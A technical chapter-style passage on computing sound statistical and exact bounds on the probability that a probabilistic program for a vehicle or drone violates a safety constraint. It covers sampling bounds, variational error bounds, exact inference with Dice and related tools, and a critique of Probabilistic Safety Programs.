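The ε in an (ε, δ) guarantee can measure additive (or absolute) error or relative error. With additive error, p̂ lies between p − ε and p + ε. With relative error, it lies between (1 − ε)p and (1 + ε)p, and the upper bound on p becomes p̂/(1 − ε). An additive ε has to be smaller than the threshold τ, but a relative ε can be much larger. For example, with a relative ε of 0.5, the check can allow any action with p̂ ≤ τ/2.

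The simplest way to get an additive guarantee is to run the program n times and count violations. For independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For an additive error of 0.0001 at 95% confidence, this is 3.689 / 0.00000002, or about 184 million runs. At a thousand runs per second, that takes more than two days. Raising the confidence by reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million multiplies the number of runs by only about four, whereas reducing the error ε by a factor of ten multiplies it by a hundred.

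A safety check often needs far fewer runs, because it only has to establish that p is at most τ. If p is above 0.001, the probability that n runs contain no violation is less than 0.999^n, which falls below 0.05 at n = 2,995. So 2,995 runs without a violation certify with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001.

Part of the difference comes from asking an easier question, and part from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every value of p, including 1/2, where estimates fluctuate most. Its one-sided version would require about 1.5 million clean runs to certify the same limit of 0.001. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) also covers the kl inequality, which accounts for the smaller fluctuations near 0 and 1. With that inequality, the required number of clean runs is 2,995, as before.

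The short test often fails to pass safe actions. After two silent readings at the crossing, the violation probability is 0.000087, well within the threshold, yet 2,995 runs that agree with the readings contain at least one violation about 23% of the time. If p is 0.0005, half the permitted risk, the test fails to pass the action 78% of the time. A designer can choose in advance to tolerate one violation, which raises the number of runs to about 4,740.

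The 5% failure probability is not a 5% chance of an accident. It is the chance of passing an action whose risk is just above the threshold, and more dangerous actions pass less often. After one silent reading, when p is 0.0017, the test wrongly passes the plan only 0.6% of the time. Whatever p is, the probability that an action passes the test and then breaks the constraint is p(1 − p)^2995, which is never more than about 0.00012. (This assumes that the program describes the world correctly.)

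A designer who wants an estimate of the risk as well as a verdict can aim for a relative error. Pradhan and Dagum (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, give the sample size

n = 4 ln(2/δ) / (pε²)

If p is 0.001, estimating it with a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million runs. Hoeffding's inequality required 184 million runs for the same precision of ±0.0001.

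Pradhan and Dagum also give a stopping rule that works without knowing p, because it fixes the number of violations instead of the number of runs. For the same 10% relative error and 95% confidence, the simulation runs until it has produced about 1,166 violations. This takes around 1.2 million runs at p = 0.001, but more than a billion at p = 0.000001. Estimating p to a given relative accuracy is therefore wasteful for very safe actions, where a crude upper bound would be enough to make the decision.

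### Computing further without losing the guarantee

Carelessly rerunning an undecided test destroys its guarantee. Suppose an action's risk is just above 0.001, and the check draws a fresh batch of 2,995 runs each time the last batch contained a violation. Each batch has a 5% chance of containing no violations. After 14 batches, the check is more likely than not to have passed the action, and with no limit on the number of batches, it will eventually pass it.

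Recomputing an ordinary confidence interval as data arrive, and stopping once it looks narrow enough, has the same flaw. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found it in most earlier work on this kind of checking, including the published correctness proofs. Markov decision processes combine chance with choices of action, and here their probabilities are unknown. In a survey of statistical model checking tools, Budde and colleagues found that only two of the ten that accept a target precision used a sound method for probabilities by default.

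Some tools also rely on the textbook interval, which is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. This is especially dangerous when violations are rare. If no run contains a violation, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the point 0 and the check passes the action, even after one run. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is based on the exact binomial distribution and maintains at least its stated confidence level for every p.

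One way to allow repeated looks is to divide δ among them, for instance half for the first look, a quarter for the second, and so on, so that the total failure probability never exceeds δ. With δ = 0.05, the first look is allowed a failure probability of 0.025, so it needs 3,688 clean runs instead of 2,995. Confidence sequences usually need fewer samples. They are series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true value at once, so the user may stop at any time and for any reason. With these and other improvements, Kueffner and colleagues' tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. Sound bounds need no adjustment for repeated looks, because every one of them is correct.

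### Bounds on a conditional probability

So far the runs have been ones that agree with the observations. When such runs are rare, many inference methods bound two weights instead. Let A be the total weight of the runs that fit the observations and violate the constraint, and let B be the total weight of those that fit the observations and satisfy it. Their sum A + B is the probability of the observations, which statisticians also call the evidence. The posterior risk is

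p = A / (A + B)

This fraction rises when A rises and falls when B rises. If A lies in [L1, U1] and B lies in [L2, U2], the risk is therefore highest when A is as large and B as small as possible, and lowest in the opposite case:

L1 / (L1 + U2) ≤ p ≤ U1 / (U1 + L2)

Suppose A is between 0.00010 and 0.00012, and B is between 0.80 and 0.90. The lower limit on p is then 0.00010 / 0.90010, or about 0.00011, and the upper limit is 0.00012 / 0.80012, or about 0.00015. The upper limit is below a threshold of 0.001, so the check can allow the action even though B is known only roughly. If the bounds on A and B come from sampling, each can fail, and the failure probabilities add up. Only two of these bounds matter for allowing an action, because the upper limit on p uses only the upper bound on A (U1) and the lower bound on B (L2).

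The type of error matters when the observations are improbable. Pradhan and Dagum explain that additive error bounds on A and on the evidence do not generally bound the error of their ratio. For example, if the estimates of A and B are 0.00001 and 0.00009, each with an additive error of up to 0.0001, then either weight could be zero and the risk could be anything from 0 to 1. Relative error bounds do bound the error of the ratio, however rare the observations are. If A and A + B are both within 10% of their estimates, the true ratio is between 0.9/1.1 and 1.1/0.9 times the estimated one, or about 18% below to 22% above it.

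Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, gives a lower bound on A + B, but the check also needs an upper bound on A. The method maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the logarithm of A + B. Suppose it shows that A + B is at least 0.80. The weights could be A = 0.0001 and B = 0.8499, which give a risk of about 0.00012, or A = 0.10 and B = 0.75, which give a risk of about 0.12. Both pairs add up to 0.85, so no lower bound on the total can distinguish them.

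A second variational run, on the violating worlds alone, does not provide the missing bound, because it gives another lower bound. Dividing one lower bound by the other can make the risk look acceptable when it is not. If the lower bounds are 0.0001 for A and 0.80 for A + B, the quotient is 0.000125. But the true values could be 0.002 and 0.90, which would make the risk 0.0022, more than twice the threshold.

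A lower bound on B is slightly more informative when the observations are yes-or-no events, because the total weight cannot exceed 1. If B is at least 0.80, the risk is at most 0.20. Certifying a risk of at most 0.001 this way would require B to be at least 0.999, which is possible only if the observations were almost certain in advance.

In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) combine the ELBO with CUBO, an upper bound on the log evidence. The log evidence minus the ELBO equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the fitted distribution to the true posterior, so CUBO minus ELBO is an upper bound on that divergence. They estimate some of the numbers by simple Monte Carlo, so the computed bound still has sampling error. A safety check can use the bound on the divergence only after it is converted into a bound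 on the risk.

### From distances between distributions to a bound on the risk

Suppose the approximate posterior gives a violation a probability of 0.0001, and the safety threshold is 0.001. The check can allow the action only if the violation's probability under the true posterior is at most 0.0009 higher than the approximate value.

Total variation distance is the most direct measure. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If the distance is d, then p is at most q + d, so the check needs a d of 0.0009 or less. Total variation is usually hard to compute, however, and variational methods work with the KL divergence instead:

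KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(world) / P(world)) over worlds drawn from Q

Pinsker's inequality, d ≤ √(KL/2), bounds the total variation distance d in terms of the KL divergence. (Beiglböck and Zona (2025), in *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation*, write the bound as √(2 KL) because they define total variation to be twice as large.) Guaranteeing d ≤ 0.0009 this way requires a KL divergence of at most 2 × 0.0009², or about 0.0000016. Huggins and colleagues report that the divergence of a variational approximation can easily range from 1 to nearly 500. Once the divergence reaches 2, the bound on the error is 1 or more, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

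A sharper argument exists for rare events. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses a reduction to a single yes-or-no event. Grouping all worlds into "violation" and "no violation" cannot increase the KL divergence, so

KL(Q‖P) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With q = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 0.00067, and it grows as p moves further above q. A divergence below 0.00067 therefore proves that p is below 0.001. This threshold is about 400 times the one Pinsker's inequality gives, but typical variational fits have divergences far above it.

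An approximation can have a small KL divergence and still be badly wrong about the probability of a rare event. Suppose a constraint fails if an obstacle is more than five metres from its estimated position. The approximation models the position error as a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, while the true posterior is a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which makes large errors much more common. The KL divergence is only about 0.12, but the bell curve gives a violation probability of about 0.0000006 when the true value is 0.038. Huggins and colleagues use distributions of this kind to show that the variance of an approximation can be arbitrarily wrong at such a small divergence.

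The chi-square distance responds more strongly when the approximation makes rare worlds too rare. It is the average of (P(world)/Q(world) − 1)² over worlds drawn from Q, and in the obstacle example it is infinite. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns it into a bound on any single event:

|p − q| ≤ √(χ² × q(1 − q))

The factor q(1 − q) makes the bound tighter for events that are rare under the approximation. With q = 0.0001, p stays within the threshold if the chi-square distance is at most 0.0081.

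The bound can still be much too loose, because it includes errors that don't affect safety. Suppose the program also infers whether a parked car is red or blue, which has no connection with the violation. The observations establish that the car is red, but the approximation gives each colour a probability of one half. If everything else is exact, the chi-square distance is 1. The bound then allows an error of about 0.01, so the upper limit on the risk is 0.0101, ten times the threshold, even though the approximation has the risk exactly right. The total variation distance is 0.5, which gives an even looser bound. Bounding A and B directly avoids this, because an error in the colour changes neither weight.

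## Exact answers by reduction to a graphical model or a Boolean formula

With exact inference, the lower and upper bounds on the violation probability are equal, so the check is always conclusive. Holtzen, Millstein and Van den Broeck (2019), in *Symbolic Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs*, recommend it for high-consequence decisions whenever it is feasible, because the answer does not depend on chance and introduces no error into later calculations. The table of five possible worlds at the crossing was exact inference by listing every world. Listing becomes impractical after a few dozen random draws, but many worlds share parts of the same calculation, and a computer that finds the shared parts can do each one only once.

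### Turning a program into a graph

If every loop in a program has a fixed length, a compiler can turn the program into a Bayesian network, which is one kind of graphical model. The crossing check with two detector readings is a small example:

```
pedestrian = sample(Bernoulli(0.1))
for i = 1 to 2:
    report[i] = sample(Bernoulli(0.95 if pedestrian else 0.02))
    observe(report[i] == false)
brake = report[1] or report[2]
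hit   = sample(Bernoulli(0.3 if pedestrian and not brake else 0))
return hit
```

The compiler first unrolls the loop by writing out its body twice. It then makes a node for each variable and draws an arrow to it from every variable used to compute it. `pedestrian` has arrows to both reports and to `hit`, both reports have arrows to `brake`, and `brake` has an arrow to `hit`. The compiler then attaches a table of conditional probabilities to each node. The table for `brake` contains only zeros and ones, because `brake` involves no randomness. Van de Meent and colleagues leave such variables out of the graph and substitute their formulas wherever the program uses them, which gives the same distribution. The probability of a complete world is the product of one entry from each table.

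The graph contains both branches of an if-statement. A random draw in the branch not taken is harmless because nothing outside that branch uses it, but an observation there would distort the posterior. Van de Meent and colleagues' rules therefore give the observation probability 1 in every world where the program does not reach it. For example, if a car uses its radar only in fog, the radar reading must not count as evidence in worlds with clear weather.

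Missing arrows in the graph save work. If a pedestrian's position at each step depends only on the previous position, an algorithm can sum out the positions one at a time without listing complete routes. The weakness of this approach is that a simple rule can need a large table. If the car brakes when any of 20 detectors reports someone, the rule is just an "or", but the table for `brake` has 2^20 rows, or about a million.

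### Counting with a decision diagram

Holtzen, Millstein and Van den Broeck went on to build Dice, a language for programs in which every random choice has finitely many outcomes. Dice translates the program into a Boolean formula, which can express an "or" of 20 variables in one line. *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* explains the method with a chain of three variables, where `flip(p)` is a coin that comes up true with probability p:

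```
x = flip(0.1)
y = if x then flip(0.2) else flip(0.3)
z = if y then flip(0.4) else flip(0.5)
return z
```

Four paths lead to a true `z`, one for each combination of `x` and `y`. Listing them gives

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.008 + 0.040 + 0.108 + 0.315 = 0.471

Factoring out the first coin gives the same answer with fewer multiplications:

0.1 × (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5) + 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.471

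To find such factorisations automatically, Dice creates one Boolean variable for each flip, here f1 to f5 in the order of the program text. The runs that return true are those that satisfy this formula:

(f1 and f2 and f4) or (f1 and not f2 and f5) or (not f1 and f3 and f4) or (not f1 and not f3 and f5)

A variable's weight is its coin's probability of coming up true if the variable is true, and 1 minus that probability if it is false. The weight of an assignment is the product of its variables' weights. Weighted model counting adds up the weights of all assignments that satisfy the formula.

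On the formula as written, this would be no faster than listing paths. Dice therefore stores the formula as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one variable at a time in a fixed order and ends in true or false. If two parts of the chart are identical, the diagram contains only one copy. Dice can then compute the count in a single pass from the bottom to the top:

| Node | Next if true | Next if false | Weight |
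|---|---|---|---|
| f4 | True | False | 0.4 |
| f5 | True | False | 0.5 |
| f2 | f4 | f5 | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48 |
| f3 | f4 | f5 | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.47 |
| f1 | f2 | f3 | 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.471 |

Nodes f2 and f3 both lead to f4 and f5, because `x` has no further influence once `y` is known. Adding another variable to the chain adds two nodes but doubles the number of paths. A chain of 20 variables has 39 nodes and more than half a million paths to a true result.

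### A second formula for the observations

The crossing check with one silent reading takes four coins: a pedestrian is present (p, weight 0.1), the detector misses (m, 0.05), it raises a false alarm (a, 0.02), and an unbraked car hits the pedestrian (u, 0.3). The program returns true if

p and m and u

which has weight 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0015. That is the probability of a hit over all runs, including those in which the detector reports something. The formula for the output cannot show which runs the observation rejects, so Dice builds a second formula for the runs that satisfy every observation. For a silent reading, it is

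(p and m) or (not p and not a)

The second formula has weight 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.887. The violation probability is the weight of the two formulas' conjunction divided by the weight of the second formula, or 0.0015 / 0.887 = 0.00169. These two weights are A and A + B from the earlier bounds, and here they are exact except for rounding.

Parts of a program need the second formula too. Suppose a function takes a value x, tosses a fair coin, observes that x or the coin is true, and returns true. Its output formula is the same as that of a function that only returns true. But if x was true with probability 0.1 before the call, it is true with probability 0.1 / 0.55, or about 0.18, afterwards. Dice can compile a function once and reuse it at every call because it keeps both formulas.

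The diagram does not contain the probabilities, so a car can reuse it when they change. If fog raises the detector's miss rate from 0.05 to 0.2, the same diagram with new weights gives 0.006 / 0.902, or about 0.0067. Reuse saves a running system most of the computation time, because building the diagram is slow and counting is fast.

### What keeps the diagram small

On seven small textbook programs, Dice took 10 to 14 milliseconds, while PSI, an exact system based on computer algebra, took 48 to 193. Larger Bayesian networks separated the two more clearly. These are some of the results for computing the distribution of a single variable:

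| Network | Paths through the program | Nodes in the diagram | Dice | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 13,000 | 73 | 0.013 s | 2.5 s |
| Alarm | 10^36 | 1,300 | 0.025 s | Over 2 hours |
| Insurance | 10^40 | 100,000 | 0.21 s | Over 2 hours |
| Water | 3 × 10^54 | 51,000 | 2.6 s | Over 2 hours |
| Munin | 2 × 10^1622 | 11,000 | 1.9 s | Over 2 hours |

Dice compared less favorably with Ace, a solver built specifically for Bayesian networks. When both tools computed the distribution of every variable, Dice was faster on three of seven networks and slower on four. On the Munin network, Dice took 67 minutes and Ace took 3.5 seconds. The networks come from fields such as medicine and insurance, so these times are a poor guide to how long a traffic scene would take.

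The size of the diagram depends mostly on conditional independence, as in the chain, where the past affects the future only through one variable. It depends only weakly on the number of paths. Combining two diagrams can produce one as large as the product of their sizes, but if they share only one variable and the tests come in a suitable order, the result is no larger than roughly the sum. Function calls often have this property, because the rest of the program depends only on what the function returns. Simple logical rules also keep the diagram small. An "or" of 20 variables takes 20 nodes, compared with the million-row table in the graphical model.

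The diagram becomes very large when many values remain relevant at once. Suppose ten cars can each be in one of eight positions, and each car's next move depends on where all the others are. Between one time step and the next, the diagram may then need a separate node for nearly every one of the 8^10 (about a billion) combinations of positions. In the worst case, exact inference in Dice is PSPACE-hard, which is probably harder than inference in a Bayesian network.

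Rare observations do not cause this problem, because adding up the weights in a diagram takes the same time whether the total is 0.9 or one in a billion. They do make rejection sampling impractical. In a code-breaking example, the program draws letters, encrypts them and observes that the result matches a given text. The time rejection sampling needed to produce ten matching runs grew exponentially with the length of the text.

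### The worst case over free choices

Dice requires a probability for every choice, including choices that another driver makes freely. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) removes this requirement by adding coins that have no assigned probability. It computes the highest probability of an outcome over all the ways to resolve those coins.

In the main example, a vehicle crosses a runway as a plane comes in to land. At each step the vehicle moves on with probability 0.5 or 0.75, depending on its speed, and nothing is known about how it picks that speed. A sensor returns the correct location 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. After readings of "left of the runway", "on the runway" and "right of the runway", the probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is at most about 3.6%, whatever speeds it picked.

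Finding this maximum is harder than it looks, because the worst choice in one part of a program may not be the worst for the whole. Gürtler and Kaminski give a program that first tosses a fair coin. On heads, it returns true with probability 0.75. On tails, someone freely picks one of two options:

- The first option passes an observation with probability 0.5 and then returns true with probability 0.5.
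- The second passes an observation with probability 0.05 and then returns true with probability 0.05.

The first option makes true far more likely when considered alone, but over the whole program the second gives a higher probability of true, 0.717 compared with 0.667. The second option nearly always fails its observation, so most of the remaining runs are ones that came up heads. Similarly, in a safety check, another driver's most dangerous behaviour can be one that makes the sensor readings improbable.

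After building the diagram, noDice converts it to a Markov decision process. On a runway with 45 locations and 45 readings, this process had about 2,200 states, compared with a million in the direct encoding that Gürtler and Kaminski gave to the model checker Storm. noDice took 1.5 seconds in total, and Storm took 8.7. But on a long chain of network servers, noDice took 67 seconds and Storm less than 0.1. Two variables are enough to describe the state of that chain, so Storm can list the states. Diagrams tend to help when the state involves many variables, as it does in traffic.

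### Distances and speeds

A Boolean formula has finitely many variables, so it cannot represent a continuous distance exactly. *Multi-Language Probabilistic Programming* (2025) addresses this by compiling the discrete part of a program as Dice does and sampling the continuous part. The combined answer has sampling error, but the samples do not have to cover the discrete choices.

Some programs with continuous quantities have exact answers. PSI tries to compute them by manipulating formulas for the distributions, but it can end with an integral that it cannot simplify. *SPPL* (Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka, 2020) avoids this by restricting the language. It represents a distribution as a tree of weighted mixtures and independent products, with a single-variable distribution at each leaf. Any condition has to break down into limits on one variable at a time.

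The example of the robot on the pavement shows what that restriction allows and rules out. After the rangefinder reading, the pedestrian's starting distance follows a bell curve centred on 5 metres. The plan is safe if the pedestrian stands still and starts at least 2.5 metres away, or walks and starts at least 4.5 metres away. Both conditions limit only the distance, so SPPL can compute the probability of safety from this posterior. However, SPPL cannot compute the posterior from the reading, because the mean of the reading is a continuous unknown. If the walking speed were continuous too, safety would depend on the distance minus twice the speed, and SPPL could not express the constraint.

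SPPL could solve 14 of the 21 benchmarks published for PSI. On those that both systems completed in Saad and colleagues' tests, SPPL was between 3 and 3,600 times faster. PSI's running time also varied with the data, from 64 to 1,890 seconds for the same query on ten datasets, so it can't be used in a vehicle that needs answers by a deadline. In Saad and colleagues' tests on rare events, SPPL computed each probability in under 2 milliseconds, while rejection sampling ran out of time before its estimate of a probability of about 3 in 100 million had converged.

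Weighted model integration can handle conditions on several continuous variables. Fuxjaeger and Belle (2018), in *Scaling up Probabilistic Inference in Linear and Non-Linear Hybrid Domains*, replace each inequality with a Boolean variable, list the assignments that satisfy the resulting formula, and integrate the probability density over the region that each assignment describes. The integrals are exact when the densities are polynomials, but Gaussian densities need numerical integration or an approximation.

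### When rounding gives a bound

The remaining option, discretisation, divides a continuous range into cells and treats each cell as one value. It gives a sound bound if each cell's probability is exact or rounded in the safe direction, and every cell that contains an unsafe point counts as unsafe.

The plan is unsafe if the walking pedestrian starts less than 4.5 metres away. If the distance is divided into cells 0.4 metres wide, the cell from 4.4 to 4.8 metres contains both safe and unsafe points. Counting the whole cell as unsafe gives an upper bound of 0.065 on the violation probability, and counting it as safe gives a lower bound of 0.018. The true value is 0.026. Judging each cell by its midpoint would also give 0.018, an approximation that in this case understates the risk. Cells 0.04 metres wide narrow the bounds to 0.024 and 0.028.

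The same caution applies to an observation whose likelihood varies within a cell. An upper bound on A must use the highest likelihood in each cell, and a lower bound on B must use the lowest.

Listing narrow cells one by one takes a lot of computation. In *Bit Blasting Probabilistic Programs*, Garg, Holtzen and colleagues (2023) instead write each value as a binary number, so a uniform distribution over 2^32 cells takes 32 fair coins, one for each digit. They prove that this also works, with somewhat more coins, for a broad family that includes exponential and many gamma distributions. The diagram for comparing two of these numbers grows linearly with the number of digits if the tests alternate between the two numbers. For 16-digit numbers, alternating takes fewer than 50 nodes, while testing all the digits of one number first takes more than 65,000.

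Garg and colleagues call a discretisation sound if every cell has exactly the right probability. This is a weaker guarantee than a sound bound on the final answer. For example, the discrete program treats two continuous values in the same cell as equal, even if one is slightly smaller and the car is therefore too close. Garg and colleagues' system, HyBit, builds bell curves from simpler pieces, and the resulting discretisation is not sound even in this weaker sense. Whether a compact exact discretisation of a bell curve exists is an open problem.

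HyBit's results are therefore approximations with no stated error, though they are often very accurate. It had the smallest error of the approximate systems on 11 of 19 benchmarks, and its errors ranged from about 2 × 10^-16 to 0.005. GuBPI, which returns sound bounds, timed out on five benchmarks and returned infinite bounds on three.

### Approximate counting by halving

When the diagram is too large to build, a computer can still estimate the count by running a logic solver on a series of Boolean formulas. For each formula, the solver either finds an assignment that satisfies it or proves that none exists. Modern solvers are often quick even with many thousands of variables, although no known method is fast on every formula.

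To use a solver for counting, one first rewrites biased coins as combinations of fair ones. Ten fair coins can approximate a probability of 0.05 as 51/1024, and more coins give a closer approximation. All assignments then have the same weight, so it is enough to count the ones that satisfy the formula.

The next step is to add a random parity constraint. The constraint includes each variable with probability 1/2, and a coin toss decides whether the number of true variables among those included must be even or odd. Any given assignment satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2, so about half the solutions remain. A second constraint leaves about a quarter, and so on. Once only a few remain, the solver can find them one by one. If 11 solutions remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 11 × 2^10 = 11,264. Repeating the procedure with new constraints and taking the median of the estimates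 protects against an unlucky draw.

This gives an (ε, δ) guarantee in relative error. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025), on the widely used counter ApproxMC, states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies between the true count divided by 1 + ε and the true count multiplied by 1 + ε. The risk is a ratio of two counts. With ε = 0.5, each estimated count is within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, so the estimated risk is within a factor of 2.25, except with probability at most 2δ. For a threshold of 0.001, the check can therefore allow any plan with an estimated risk of up to 0.00044. After two silent readings at the crossing, the true risk is 0.000087 and the estimate is at most 0.0002, so the plan passes.

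A single solver call is sometimes enough for an upper bound. A lemma in *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) implies that if a formula has at least 2^(k+5) solutions, at least one of them satisfies all k random constraints with probability 0.967 or more. Suppose a program without observations uses 40 fair coins, and the solver proves that no violating assignment satisfies all 20 random constraints. Then, with about 97% confidence, there are fewer than 2^25 violating assignments, and the violation probability is below 2^25 / 2^40, or about 0.00003. If three independent sets of constraints each rule out every violating assignment, the chance of being wrong falls below 0.00004.

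As violations become rarer, sampling needs more runs, while halving needs fewer constraints because there are fewer solutions to halve. The computational burden of halving falls on the solver, since each constraint involves about half of all the variables, and long parity constraints are hard to solve. Shorter ones are easier, but *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) notes that they give a weaker guarantee. It also proves that the variance of the estimate depends on how unevenly the chosen parities split the solutions. For instance, if every solution has an even number of true values among the first three variables, a constraint on exactly those three keeps either all the solutions or none.

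*Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs* (Chistikov, Dimitrova and Majumdar, 2014) extends this kind of counting to solvers that also handle arithmetic, so a formula can contain statements about distances as well as coins. The method has a formal error bound, and the number of solver calls it needs grows only polynomially. The paper applies it to loop-free probabilistic programs that include free choices. The time each call takes is still a problem for a vehicle, because the same solver may answer one question in milliseconds and fail to answer a similar one before the car reaches the crossing.

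## Fast variational inference in Probabilistic Safety Programs

In Probabilistic Safety Programs, Kapoor and colleagues gave up exact answers to make the check fast enough to run in flight. They argue that their approximation can only err on the side of caution. This is true only if the number computed for each safety condition is a lower bound and combining those numbers also gives a lower bound.

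### From the program to a Boolean graph

In their first example, a drone has to avoid obstacles that it has only partly seen. From its sensor data it learns a linear classifier, a list of weights w for which the sign of the weighted sum w · x tells whether there is an obstacle at location x. The data leave w uncertain, so the program draws it from a bell curve and then tests every planned location:

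```
w    = sample(Normal(Mu, Sigma))
safe = true
for i = 1 to 10:
    safe = safe and (w · x[i] > 0)    # positive means no obstacle
return safe
```

The only query is the probability that this program returns true, which must be at least 0.999 if the risk threshold is 0.001. General-purpose systems must answer many other kinds of query, so this restriction makes a faster method possible.

The compiler turns the program into a graph much as in the crossing check with two readings, but first splits each expression into elementary operations with at most two inputs. The nodes for operations such as `and` have finite tables, but the nodes for w and w · x[i] do not because they are continuous.

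Inference removes the continuous nodes. Each comparison, such as w · x[3] > 0, has continuous inputs and a true-or-false result. For each comparison θ, the method uses variational inference to approximate

P(θ = true) = the integral of the density of the random draws over the region where θ holds

The remaining nodes are all Boolean with known tables, and Kapoor and colleagues describe inference on them as straightforward. In the obstacle program, these nodes form a chain of "and" operations, which a computer can evaluate in a single pass.

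### The argument for caution

Kapoor and colleagues state that the variational approximation never exceeds the integral, so each condition gets at most its true probability. If the program never negates θ, making θ true can only help the final answer to be true. For independent conditions,

P(safe) = P(safe | θ false) + P(θ) × [P(safe | θ true) − P(safe | θ false)]

The bracketed expression cannot be negative, so underestimating P(θ) can only lower the result. Repeating this for each condition gives a lower bound on the probability that the plan is safe.

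Negation turns a lower bound into an upper bound. If θ has probability 0.95 and the lower bound is 0.90, "not θ" gets a probability of 0.10 when the true value is 0.05. The battery program negates "high" in "not high, or good battery", but the planned height is an input and not a random quantity, so negating it introduces no error. A programmer who needs to negate a random condition can rewrite "not (distance > 2)" as "distance ≤ 2" and compute a lower bound for that directly.

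### Speed and accuracy in simulation

Kapoor and colleagues tested the variational method on three programs: obstacle avoidance, battery-aware flight and avoiding another car. For each program, they generated 50 random settings of the distributions' parameters and checked a set of prepared trajectories. They ran the same checks using Markov chain Monte Carlo with several sample sizes. The variational method was faster on all three programs, and the difference grew with the length of the trajectory. At 300 steps, it took less than 0.003 seconds on average.

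The method misclassified fewer than 4% of trajectories in every case. The paper calls these errors both "false negatives" and "false positives", but defines them as safe trajectories classified as unsafe. It gives no rate for the more dangerous error, classifying an unsafe trajectory as safe, which it describes as impossible. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the method is fast and slightly over-cautious, but they don't test the central claim that it never classifies an unsafe trajectory as safe.

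The final demonstration is a simulated drone on the air-race course at the Las Vegas Motor Speedway. The drone has to pass through six gates in order, stay above 75 feet, keep between two crowd lines and avoid unmapped obstacles. A simulated lidar with a range of 90 metres supplies the data for the classifier. In each planning cycle, the path planner, RRT*, grows a tree of possible routes from 300 random points, and the safety program removes edges that look dangerous. The drone flies part of the shortest remaining route, then plans again. The published path runs to the fourth gate and avoids two unmapped obstacles.

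The planner kept every edge with more than a 50% chance of being collision-free, which is a very weak requirement for a whole route. If ten edges were each clear with probability 0.6, independently, the route would be clear with probability 0.006. The edges share one classifier, so the true probability is probably higher, but the planner never computes it. The demonstration shows that the check is fast enough to run inside a planner, but provides little evidence about how safe the resulting flights are.

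### What a variational objective bounds

Variational inference can produce a real lower bound on the probability of a condition. Choose a simple distribution q that puts all of its probability where θ holds. Then

the average of ln(p(w) / q(w)) over draws from q ≤ ln P(θ)

where p is the density the program gives to w. The left-hand side is the ELBO from the earlier discussion of bounds, applied to the event θ. In these programs the sensor data enter as means and variances, so P(θ) is a plain probability and not a ratio of two weights, and a lower bound on it is all that the check needs.

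The bound can be loose. For example, if w follows a standard normal distribution and θ is the condition w > −1, the probability of θ is 0.841, but the best lower bound from a q that is uniform over an interval is only 0.748. Even for a condition that is certain to hold, no such q gives a bound above 0.838. For a bound of 0.999, q must almost exactly match the true distribution of w given θ, with a KL divergence from q to that distribution of at most 0.001.

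Practitioners more often fit q to the whole posterior and then compute the probability of the safe region under q. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true probability. Suppose the errors in a pedestrian's estimated position and speed both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If q is a product of two independent Gaussians, which is a common choice, the q with the highest ELBO has a standard deviation of only 0.44 for the position error. If the constraint fails when the position error exceeds three metres, the true violation probability is 0.00135, but under q it is about three in a trillion.

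Kapoor and colleagues do not say which objective or family of distributions they use, so their claim of a lower bound is hard to assess. The omission hardly matters for their three examples, because every comparison in them puts a limit on a normally distributed quantity, and the normal distribution function gives the probability directly. In the obstacle program, w · x has mean Mu · x and variance xᵀ Sigma x, so this step needs no variational approximation.

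### Approximations with stated errors

Programs with curved motion or non-Gaussian noise need an approximation, and some recent methods bound its error. Many of these bounds use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Huggins and colleagues prove that if the quadratic form of this distance is at most ε, then the means and standard deviations of the two distributions differ by at most ε. The bounds they compute are conservative. In a standard statistical example about eight schools, the bound was 15, while the actual errors in the mean and standard deviation were 0.14 and 0.03.

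A small W does not by itself give an accurate violation probability, because a tiny shift can carry a lot of probability across a safety limit. Widening the safety margin by some distance s solves this. At most (W/s)² of the probability has to move by s or more, so

true violation probability ≤ approximate probability of breaking the wider margin + (W/s)²

If W is one centimetre and s is half a metre, the extra term is 0.0004. The price is half a metre of clearance.

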